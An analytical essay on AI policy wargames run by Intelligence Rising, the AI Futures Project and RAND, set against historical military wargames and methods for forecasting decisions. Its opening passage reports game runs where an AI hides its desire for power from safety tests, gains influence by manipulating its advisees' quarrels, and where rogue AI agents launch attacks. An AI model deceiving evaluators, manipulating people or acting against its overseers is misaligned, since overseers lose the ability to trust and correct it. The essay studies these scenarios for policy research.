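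Free play also produced developments that few designers would have listed as options. Missile strikes destroyed data centres, which made Taiwan more valuable because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining computing power. The labs' safety tests checked for blatant misconduct, which the AI avoided, so they missed its desire for power. During a power struggle inside an American lab, much depended on who physically controlled the computers and wrote the AI's standing instructions. The AIs also gained influence by advising all the key people and exploiting their quarrels, although the player doubted that real systems would be quite so persuasive.

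The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence. Governments sometimes leave power to the leading company, cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes a battlefield, and a few games have reached a third world war. The arrival of superintelligence is hardly a finding, since the game fixes the pace of AI progress. The games also don't provide independent support for *AI 2027*, which drew on early runs and which the Montréal organisers recommend that players read before they come.

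### RAND's emergency meetings

Nobody plays the opponent in RAND's exercises. Ten to 16 people spend two hours as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss courses of action that imaginary staff have drafted and recommend one to the president. They then get a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened. RAND writes both briefings beforehand, so the committee's recommendation doesn't affect the second one.

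RAND calls these the "Day After" exercises. Rich Girven (2025) counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives the number as "hundreds". RAND Europe adapted the format in 2026 for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

| Scenario | Runs | First briefing | Second briefing |
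|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, robots and utilities and kills 26 people in Los Angeles | Rogue AI agents did it, and they are spreading worldwide |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months | A US company says it has AGI and asks for government support |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | Criminals use a model that the government has backed for cyberattacks | An open-weight rival has the same abilities and few safeguards |

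In Robot Insurgency, the main dispute was over who had attacked. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on the attacker. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and thought the United States should act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they thought the United States would want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks.

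Participants could not settle who was responsible, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was. They chose to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They then found that they did not know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could organise a shutdown at all. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

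Of the 50 participants in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The mix ranged from eleven officials and no analysts in one run to one official among twelve people in another. Smith and colleagues combine the discussions, so their findings describe what came up across the runs, not how a committee of experienced officials would decide.

Participants in the Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about how much it matters to reach AGI first, although all had heard the same briefing (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). Those who thought the first country would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive steps, even at the risk of a crisis with China, and were willing to cut short the government's normal procedures. Those who cared most about threats to humanity would have given up part of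 the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants agreed more on the company's request, and often proposed investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive government data.

The European sessions put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of a cabinet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating whether the wave of attacks was a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. The government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. It also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the model's risks. In the second turn, the government lost whatever leverage it had, because pressuring one company does nothing about an open-weight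 rival that anyone can download. Participants also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

A later report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants argued over whether AI had strengthened an old threat or created a new one, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance.

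Every RAND report ends by listing capabilities and plans that the government lacks, partly because the researchers used the exercises to look for them. They set out to learn which issues participants struggled with, which capabilities participants wished they had and which plans somebody should write, and the notetakers listened for those things. A participant who thought the government was already well prepared would have had little to add.

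### What the designers decide beforehand

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Depends on players' research, along a fixed tree | Follows *AI 2027* unless players agree to pause | Fixed |
| The crisis | Comes out of play | Comes out of play, from a fixed start | Fixed |
| The rival's moves | Another team | Another player | Fixed |
| Whether the AI is safe | Dice at the end | Dice at the start | Part of the script |
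| Time between turns | Two years | One to three months | One week, in Robot Insurgency |

Some of the agreement between the three series comes from their designs. Cyberattacks dominate all of them, but Intelligence Rising gives each team a score for cyber power, the AI Futures exercise begins after a theft, and two of the three RAND scenarios in the earlier table start with an attack. Players might have hacked each other without this encouragement, but these exercises can't show whether they would have.

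Late diplomacy also went badly in all three exercises. Hurried negotiations on the last turn of Intelligence Rising rarely satisfied both states, the cautious China ran out of time, and European officials found international talks too slow to help in the crisis. But the exercises leave little time for diplomacy. Intelligence Rising is deliberately fast, and the other two begin when the emergency is close or has already started. The results are a good argument for negotiating early if AI develops that quickly, but they are not evidence that it will.

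The officials' ignorance of their own side is harder to attribute to the scenario design. RAND's scenarios deliberately withhold the attacker's identity or a reliable assessment of the model, but the participants drew on what they knew of their own agencies when they identified the lack of a shutdown plan, a list of exposed systems and a threshold for a national crisis. Anyone with access to the agencies could check whether these are missing.

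Much also depended on what the decision-makers believed about AI, a finding that owes little to the rules. The committees in Two Moonshots split along those lines after identical briefings, and a change in one government's beliefs was the main difference between the two unusual AI Futures games. Roussel and colleagues' model of two states represents these beliefs with a single number for how bad losing control would be, and the result is a race or a pause depending on its size. RAND's participants disagreed within one committee about how bad it would be. Someone forecasting Washington's choice would learn more from finding out which people with these differing views will be in the room, and which of them the president listens to, than from running the exercise again with a different group.

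The exercises provide much less evidence about labs. In RAND's scenarios, a company's actions, such as asking for help or handing over a flattering risk assessment, are written into the briefing. In the other two series, people do play the labs, but few of the players run a lab in real life. Four of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were for AI companies. Another 29 were for students, academics, training courses, think tanks or charities, so the person who decided that Alphabet would not wait had probably never faced a similar decision.

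## How far can the outcome of a wargame be trusted?

The AI games are only a few years old, so few of their outcomes can be compared with real events yet. Armies and navies have played wargames for two centuries, and some of the wars and emergencies they rehearsed have since happened. A game may resemble later events because of what the organisers assumed or because of what the players chose. Only the players' choices are evidence about how actors decide.

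### Newport and the Pacific war

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, simulated a war with Japan well over a hundred times, by the historian Michael Vlahos's count. In 1960 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told students there that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". A Hoover Institution essay treats the remark as part of a myth about the games. In a longer version of the quotation, printed in *War Games* (2013), a post on the naval blog Navy Matters, Nimitz made an exception for the kamikaze attacks late in the war.

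That is a large exception. In the Philippines campaign alone, kamikaze pilots hit 130 Allied ships, sank 20 and killed at least 1,400 sailors, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Antiaircraft Problem*. Japan chose to send pilots to crash into ships, and apparently none of the Americans who played Japan had thought of it.

The number of games also makes the remark less impressive. If each game had only a 5% chance of including a particular event of the real war, the chance that at least one of 120 games included it would be 1 − 0.95<sup>120</sup>, or 99.8%. Officers who had seen that many variations would recognise almost anything, but nobody could have told them in 1935 which variation to believe. The Hoover essay instead credits the games with getting a generation of officers to think about aircraft and submarines, and with helping to push the Navy towards carriers and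 amphibious landings.

Fleet exercises at sea came closer to a forecast. In at least four of them in the 1920s and 1930s, American carriers achieved surprise in mock attacks on Pearl Harbor, according to a U.S. Navy history of the base's defences. Japan launched a real surprise carrier attack there in December 1941. The exercises had correctly shown that such an attack could work, and the admirals in charge knew it, but the exercises had not shown whether or when Japan would try one.

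### Vietnam

In early 1964, some of President Johnson's advisers believed that bombing North Vietnam would save the South. The Pentagon tried out the idea in a game on 6–9 April, which the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964) documents. Three teams of about 15 people played two moves, and the control team judged the results without fixed rules.

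Ford, a CIA officer who took part, describes the game in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. In the game, North Vietnam answered the bombing by sending more troops south, and the United States could then either expand the war and risk Chinese intervention, or back down and lose credibility. In September a more senior group, including the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the Air Force chief Curtis LeMay, played SIGMA II, which also ended in stalemate. The real bombing began within months and went on for more than three years without making Hanoi give in.

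This is the best example on record of a wargame predicting correctly. The players foresaw how an adversary would respond to pressure, and there is a written record of it. The prediction also doesn't depend on one lucky game, because Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, reviewed the series from 1962 to 1967 and found the same result under different scenarios, rules and players.

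It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the method. According to Ford, an interagency panel of intelligence officers had doubted the bombing theory weeks before SIGMA I, by reasoning alone, and intelligence officers were well represented on all three teams. The game may have drawn out what they already believed. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. He turned out to be wrong, but it was a fair kind of objection, since under free adjudication the controllers decide what the bombs achieve.

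Some later accounts also overstate how accurate the games were. In SIGMA II, the officer playing the president sent in the Marines on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real Marines landed on 8 March. Yet according to a Hoover Institution announcement, the game "accurately predicted the dates" of both the landing and the bombing campaign.

### A fleet put back afloat

Millennium Challenge 2002 tested a new American doctrine for winning wars quickly. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, some in live manoeuvres and some in simulations, according to the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. Paul Van Riper, a Marine general, commanded the enemy. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) recounts that his side defeated the simulated US battle group in ten minutes by launching attacks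 from commercial ships and using other unconventional means.

The exercise's controllers then ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, Van Riper says the controllers reached that ruling by working back from the fewest ships the American side needed to continue. A retired naval officer had judged the losses to be much heavier. Allowing for a software fault that had stopped the ships from shooting down air-launched missiles reduced his count of the losses by one cruiser.

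Van Riper lists many other limits. His forces could not start attacks at night, because the controllers lacked staff for a second shift. He could not shoot down a transport aircraft, because the computer handling American deployments was short of memory and nobody could stop or change the run. The Americans fired 117 missiles of two advanced types, though he reckoned that at most 50 could have existed. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's units.

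Refloating the fleet was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting to train, but after that the exercise could no longer test the doctrine. Van Riper had a stake in the matter, though his complaints are specific enough to check against the exercise's messages, several of which he reproduces.

Whether his victory correctly predicted a real war depends on how broadly the prediction is worded. The National Security Archive quotes the view that the exercise foreshadowed the troubles the United States had in Iraq. Cheap, improvised weapons did hurt American forces there, but Iraq did not cripple the fleet at the start of the war in 2003, and Baghdad fell in three weeks.

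### A pandemic and an invasion

From 13 to 16 August 2019, four months before Covid-19 appeared, officials from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, according to HuffPost, citing The New York Times, tourists spread a flu that began in China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

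The Crimson Contagion exercise is better judged by what participants discovered about their own institutions than by how closely its scenario resembled the COVID-19 pandemic. The organisers wrote the scenario, and influenza planners had long expected a new strain to emerge in Asia. The US health department's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a country that could not make enough masks and would lose foreign supplies to other buyers. In the exercise, federal agencies did not know who was responsible for what, and states closed schools at different times, which caused confusion. All of these problems occurred in the spring of 2020.

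One finding turned out to be wrong. HHS noted that the federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable because a flu pandemic isn't a "major disaster" under the Stafford Act, the law that opens the fund. In March 2020 President Trump declared an emergency under that act, and within a month he had approved major-disaster declarations for all fifty states. The participants correctly identified shortages and confusion, which already existed and which anyone could have inspected, but they misjudged how a president would apply the law.

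Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, staff at Marine Corps University began a four-day game of the invasion's opening. *The Wargame Before the War*, which the organisers wrote for War on the Rocks after the fighting started, reports only two major deviations from the real campaign, one of them a stronger Russian push towards Kyiv from the north-west. But the game assumed the invasion, so it gives no evidence about Putin's decision to invade. It also covered only the first several days, and Russia abandoned the attack on Kyiv within weeks.

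Other leading experts grossly overestimated the Russian army and expected a quick, decisive war, according to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War*. Regnier, who studied a RAND board game about the Baltic states, notes that it suggested Russia could take them within 36 hours. Ukraine was a different war, so it doesn't refute that result, but a designer who misjudges an army will misjudge it in every scenario. The RAND researchers behind such games thought the matter serious enough to hold a series of discussions on it in mid-2022, which Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*.

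The Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* describes a later game, played after the invasion, in which every team predicted an indefinite stalemate unless the two sides negotiated. The teams thought Ukraine was too weak to go on the offensive and drive Russia out. They correctly predicted a long war but did not foresee that Ukraine would retake most of the Kharkiv region that September and the city of Kherson in November.

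### The games nobody remembers

Writers keep returning to these games because something in them came true. Suppose that military colleges, ministries and think tanks play 500 serious games a year, and that one in fifty resembles later events by luck. Ten games a year would then seem uncanny, and the other 490 would go unreported. Many games are secret and no one has published a full list, so there is no hit rate to compare with a baseline. The State of AI Report's predictions have a hit rate because their misses are also on record. The SIGMA games are stronger evidence than Nimitz's remark largely because historians can examine the whole series, not just the game that best matched events.

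Even a complete record of one game gives little evidence of how often its outcome would recur. If something happens in 3 of 4 runs, the obvious estimate is 75%. But an outcome with a true chance of 50% would occur in at least 3 of 4 runs 31% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%. For an outcome seen in a single run, the interval is 2.5% to 100%. For one seen in 30 of 40 runs, it narrows to 59% to 87%.

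Some AI games have been played only a few times. RAND had played Robot Insurgency four times when it published its report, and the AI Futures Project's game with an unusually cautious American government was played once. In about 40 games of Intelligence Rising, no team about to deploy ever waited for the sake of safety. That is the game's firmest result, but even if those games were independent, the true chance of waiting could still be as high as 9%.

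More runs reduce only this error, not the effect of players knowing that they are in a game. With nothing real to lose, they may try a bold move to see what happens or to impress a colleague. But Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), a study of 26 declassified American games, found experienced officials and officers reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Nobody knows in which direction the lack of real stakes biases the outcome of a game about AI.

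Repeated runs also don't make a few players behave like an institution. Teams in Intelligence Rising usually have two or three members, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report. Two people can settle in five minutes an American policy that several agencies would spend months fighting over, and one eccentric player can overturn it. The designers also dropped teams that neither built advanced AI nor governed those who did, after finding in early versions that such teams had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Such actors may have little influence in the real world too, or the finding may only reflect the moves the game offered them.

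The adjudicator's beliefs also affect every run. The Intelligence Rising facilitators ruled differently on nationalising a company and on how safe an advanced system was, so the same moves could lead to different outcomes. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, which made it less likely that someone with very different beliefs would become a facilitator.

### Playing one game many times

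Some researchers have tried to turn wargames into experiments. They keep the scenario, roles and rules the same, change one condition, and have many groups play each version. If players are too bold or the adjudicator has odd beliefs, this should distort both versions about equally, so the difference between their results can still be informative.

In *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) proposed online games as a way to collect far more plays than in-person games allow. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that wargames are worthwhile mainly for studying rare events and decisions that scholars can't otherwise observe. A lab's choice about whether to deploy a dangerous system fits both descriptions.

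*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, is the largest well-documented example. Its 580 players formed small teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a rival. The researchers created four versions of the crisis by varying whether teams learned that their own nuclear command systems had a weakness hackers could use, and whether they learned that they had a way into the rival's systems.

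Teams unsure of their own command systems showed no immediate urge to strike first, although many theorists had feared that a state in that position would do so before it lost the ability to strike at all. The larger danger was that a way into the rival's systems made teams confident and encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. Teams with a weakness in their own systems were drawn to giving lower commanders launch authority in advance, or to automating it, which raises the risk of an accident.

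A single game could have produced either result. Even this sample is modest. If each team had five members, there were 116 teams, or 29 for each version, and a difference between two versions would have to reach about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The teams also faced a written scenario, so the results are better evidence of how a cabinet might lean at the start of a crisis than of how two cabinets would wear each other down.

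The most useful evidence on whether ordinary players would make the same choices as experts comes from outside wargaming. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) gathered 162 comparisons in which researchers had tested the same experimental change on political elites and on the general public. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume, and much of the gap in their opinions came from differences in traits like age, sex and education, not from what the elites knew. If this holds for wargames, games played by students could show in which direction a change pushes decisions, though not how often a real cabinet would take a given step. But these were mostly survey experiments lasting minutes, and a chief executive has commercial knowledge that survey respondents lack.

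Suppose a designer suspects that stricter inspection raises the chance of a safe ending from 50% to 75%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 58 runs of each version. With ten players and four hours a run, that is 4,640 player-hours, more than three times the number Girven counted for RAND's first 52 games. No AI game with people in the roles of labs and governments has yet reached this scale, because it takes so much of the players' time.

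### The AI games against events

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the patterns that recurred across their 43 games. The last game took place in July 2024, so events since then are a fair test of those patterns. The table covers the patterns that concern national blocs, theft, government intervention and agreements.

| Pattern in the games | Events from August 2024 to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
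| American companies side with Washington and want something in return | The heads of the main US labs signed an accord with Trump that has no penalties | Borne out |
| A Chinese company and Beijing act as one | Several labs compete and publish their models under loose supervision | Contradicted so far |
| Actors take AI secrets from one another | A court case and a public accusation, described below | Borne out |
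| Theft of the best model changes who is ahead | No publicly known case | Untested |
| Governments react late | The US rule on data centres abroad came after Chinese labs had begun using them | Borne out |
| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president undoes earlier commitments | Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office | Borne out |
| Governments try to take over leading labs near the end | Contracts and pledges, but no takeover | Untested |
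| Rivals cooperate only when a government brings them together | Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slowdown two weeks before the White House Accord | Contradicted, though only in words |
| Signatories of an agreement cheat | The Accord is two months old and vague enough to be hard to break | Untested |
| A lab about to deploy never waits for safety | Anthropic held back Mythos, and OpenAI paused frontier training | Contradicted, but not at the level the games are about |

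In January 2026, a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while working with companies in China. A month later, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Neither is the last-turn theft that decides games. Training on a rival model's answers is a way to catch up without a break-in, and the published patterns don't include it.

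Real blocs are also less unified than the game can show. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. A player on the American team who proposed this would have had to justify it to the others, and Nvidia has no team in the game that could propose it.

Of the ten patterns in the games, events have borne out four, contradicted three and left three untested. Anyone following the news in July 2024 would have expected the four that were borne out. Prosecutors had already charged Ding, the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and regulators are usually late. The facilitators had also partly built that lateness into the rules. The games were therefore no better than ordinary expectations on these four patterns, and worse on how Beijing treats its labs and on whether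 a lab would ever hold back.

Defenders of the games can fairly reply that little more than one two-year turn has passed since July 2024, while the patterns the facilitators care about most appear in the last one or two turns. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave up a decisive lead to a rival that was about to take it. That situation would really test the claim that nobody waits, but no lab is known to have been in one yet.

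## Which method has predicted decisions best when tested?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not write the patterns in their games as forecasts, so whoever scores them has to decide what counts as a government reacting late. A proper test requires settling such definitions before anyone knows the outcome. It needs a precise question with a deadline, a source for settling the answer, a probability and a baseline. For example, a forecast could be scored on "Will the Commerce Department publish another rule on chips in foreign data centres by 30 June 2027?" but not on "Will Washington get tougher on AI?"

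The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

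In this invented example, the baseline is how often such things happened in earlier half-years.

| Event in the next six months | Forecaster | Baseline | Outcome | Forecaster's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US law requires approval before a frontier model's release | 5% | 10% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| A leading US lab pauses frontier training for a week | 30% | 5% | Yes | 0.4900 | 0.9025 |
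| Washington tightens its chip rules again | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |
| The US and China sign a binding AI treaty | 10% | 2% | No | 0.0100 | 0.0004 |
| Average | | | | 0.148 | 0.268 |

The forecaster clearly beats the baseline, but only because of the pause. If no lab had paused, the forecaster would have scored 0.048, worse than the baseline's 0.043. Important decisions are often rare, so a test with only a few questions can easily rank the worse method first.

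The Brier score can also separate forecasts that a count of right answers would treat as equal. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, describes a dispute over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher, John Wiley. (This is J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, not the Armstrong of the race model.) The predictions of people who simply judged the dispute implied a 12% chance that the contract would end, while role-playing implied 42%. The contract did end. Both methods had made that the less likely outcome, so a count would mark both wrong, but role-playing has the better Brier score, 0.34 compared with 0.77 (lower is better).

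### Students against game theorists

The most direct comparison of methods on real decisions comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then in New Zealand. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), he describes how the electricity company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators in a newly divided market. The executives ignored the behaviour in the role-play because it was so different from what they expected. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

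To test whether this was more than luck, Green collected six real conflicts, four of them from earlier research by Armstrong. They included a sit-in by Dutch artists who wanted more government support, a pay dispute between American football players and team owners, and an argument inside British Steel over how many new plants to buy. Most of the descriptions hid the parties' identities, for example by calling the Netherlands "Histavia" and British Steel "Zenith". Each description came with three to six possible decisions. Green also asked participants whether they recognised the case.

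The role-players were mostly university students. In the British Steel case, ten students played the managers. In a dispute over nurses' pay, two played hospital managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Each student read one role and a description of the conflict, usually in no more than two pages. The group then met, argued in character until it reached a decision or ran out of time, and marked the matching option on the list. Most groups took an hour or less.

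A second set of students read the same kind of material and picked the option they thought most likely, without role-playing. Green also wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 sent back forecasts. They had a median of about six years' experience in the field and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

On average across the six conflicts, the role-playing groups chose the real decision 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided students 28%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

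Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one, for reasons that became part of the debate. The percentages of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts are below.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-playing students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
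| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliances sold through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel's new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's river dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If the game theorists had been equally good, they would have had a 1 in 256 chance of losing every comparison. This calculation counts conflicts rather than groups because groups that play the same conflict share a briefing and any hints it contains. Green found that the most common answer among the role-playing groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

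These results surprised people. Before hearing them, 77 academics, students, managers and others interested in conflicts had told Green and Armstrong what they expected, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-playing novices and 30% for novices using their own judgement.

### Were the game theorists given a fair test?

Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, criticised the first study in the same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theory better than those Green had picked. In reply, Green tested three new conflicts. To choose them, Green looked for game theorists who had published predictions about real conflicts, then looked for cases of the same kinds. One was a struggle over a common resource (Iraq and Syria nearly went to war over the Euphrates in 1975), and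 another was a company's attempt to enter a new market. The game theorists did better on the new conflicts than on the earlier ones, with 39% of their predictions right, but the role-players got 63% right.

Panalba, the conflict that Green dropped, is harder to settle. A drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product that was harming some of its users. The game theorists were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the role-players and 34% for the unaided students. Armstrong excluded the conflict because nobody played the other side. Without it, the game theorists' average falls from 37% to 28%, which is no better than chance. Armstrong had argued before the study that role-playing works best for conflicts with interaction, so the exclusion was not invented to fit the data. But the later averages describe only conflicts in which the parties deal with each other.

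Another objection is that few of the game theorists seem to have used game theory. Green had five economics students read the experts' short explanations and rate from 0 to 10 how far each one had applied it. The average was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. Green replies that the study tested what game theorists do when given a practical problem, and that they knew the purpose of the study. That is reasonable, but Green also concedes that there is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. So the experiments are good evidence of how well game theorists' opinions predict decisions, but much weaker evidence about models like Gan's or Tan's, which took far more than 40 minutes to build.

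The answer lists made every method look more accurate. In six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong compiled the options after the conflict was over, so the real decision was always on the list. Some options also matched the real outcome only loosely, so Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from 0 to 10. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random picks 4.1, which left the methods in the same order. The ratings address the loose matches, but they don't test how well each method predicts a decision that nobody had thought to list.

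Armstrong defends the small number of game theorists by arguing that they were judging other people's behaviour, for which five to twenty experts are usually enough. Those who volunteered were also probably the most interested. But Armstrong was not a neutral referee. He had supplied much of the material and told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if it answered the reviewers' substantive concerns. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, maintains that the criticisms do not change the conclusion and invites advocates of game theory to repeat the study. The 62% result is impressive, but both men believed in the method and no one outside their partnership has repeated the study.

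### Thinking about a role and playing it

Role-playing needs rooms, volunteers and several groups, but it predicted decisions better than having one person imagine each side's point of view. In *Role thinking* (2009, published in a journal in 2011), Green and Armstrong tested the two methods with nine conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval college, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to imagine themselves as the parties and then forecast the decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-years 33%, compared with 28% for chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

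So the gain seems to come from the exchange between players. A manager may plan to offer no more than 5% and then give way when an angry nurse rejects that offer to her face. Someone imagining both characters does not feel that pressure. The outsiders whom Wright and colleagues would bring into intuitive-logics exercises react in role but do not negotiate, and Green and Armstrong's results are a reason to let them negotiate.

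Structured analogies, another method that takes little effort, did help. Experts list past situations that resemble the one in question, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and say which of the possible outcomes each one ended in. Someone else then uses the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. Green and Armstrong tested this on the same eight conflicts in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004 working paper, final version 2007). Experts who only gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time.

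The rule is deliberately mechanical. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same experts' lists of analogies would have got 45% right.

The method can also mislead. In one questionnaire, an expert on the telephone takeover listed a bank takeover (similarity 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The rule selects the bank takeover, which predicts that the buyer would get the whole company at the offered price. But the buyer, Alltel, got only the mobile telephone business, the outcome that matched the least similar case. The method was right 8% of the time for that conflict.

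Experts who could think of at least two analogies, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60% of the time. That would make them as accurate as role-playing groups, but the figure is based on 23 forecasts and comes from one of several subgroups that Green and Armstrong examined. Neither years of experience in conflict management nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped. For a question such as whether a lab will go on withholding a dangerous model, this suggests asking people who have personally handled a drug recall or kept a software flaw secret until a fix was ready, which would take each of them about half an hour.

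### A model that forecasts for a living

Green searched for evidence that game theory predicts real conflicts and wrote to 474 addresses, mostly game theorists', to ask for more. None of the 18 replies contained substantive evidence. The best-known commercial record belongs to Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist who has sold forecasts to governments and companies since the early 1980s.

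Bueno de Mesquita's most cited model starts with a single scale for the issue. Experts score each party's position on the scale, its influence, and its salience, which is how much the party cares about this issue compared with others. A party's weight is its influence multiplied by its salience. The example below uses invented numbers for a US bill on AI. A position of 0 means purely voluntary reporting, 40 means compulsory outside audits, 70 means the government can block a dangerous model, and 100 means every release needs a licence.

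| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 10 | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Frontier labs | 40 | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Senate committee | 70 | 80 | 70% | 56 |
| Safety campaigners | 100 | 30 | 100% | 30 |

The first forecast is the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. The weights add up to 185, so half is 92.5. Counting up from the lowest position, the White House has 36, and adding the labs brings the total to 99, which is more than half. The forecast is therefore the labs' position of 40, compulsory audits.

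Then the parties start to bargain. Each considers whether to challenge each of the others, and estimates its chances from whom the rest would support. Suppose the committee challenges the labs. In a simplified version of the calculation, each party supports the side it is closer to, and its support equals its weight times how many points closer it is, which is 30 for all four. The White House and the labs together give the labs' side 2,970, while the committee and the campaigners give the committee's side 2,580. The committee's chance of winning is therefore 2,580 out of 5,550, or 46%.

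Given these odds, the committee may prefer to offer a concession. The full model also estimates how each party sees its rivals and how much risk it will accept. After the offers, some parties change their positions and the model finds a new median. The rounds continue until further bargaining is not worth the effort.

The result can depend heavily on one expert's judgement of how interested the president is. If the White House's salience were 20% instead of 40%, its weight would fall to 18, and the White House and the labs together would no longer reach the halfway mark. The first forecast would then move from 40 (compulsory audits) to 70 (a power to block models).

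### Where the 90% comes from

Articles about Bueno de Mesquita often say that the CIA found his model to be 90% accurate. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who described the agency's use of the model in its journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1987. Analysts had used a commercial version called Policon on scores of political questions in more than 30 countries since 1982, and Feder reported that its forecasts were right about 90% of the time.

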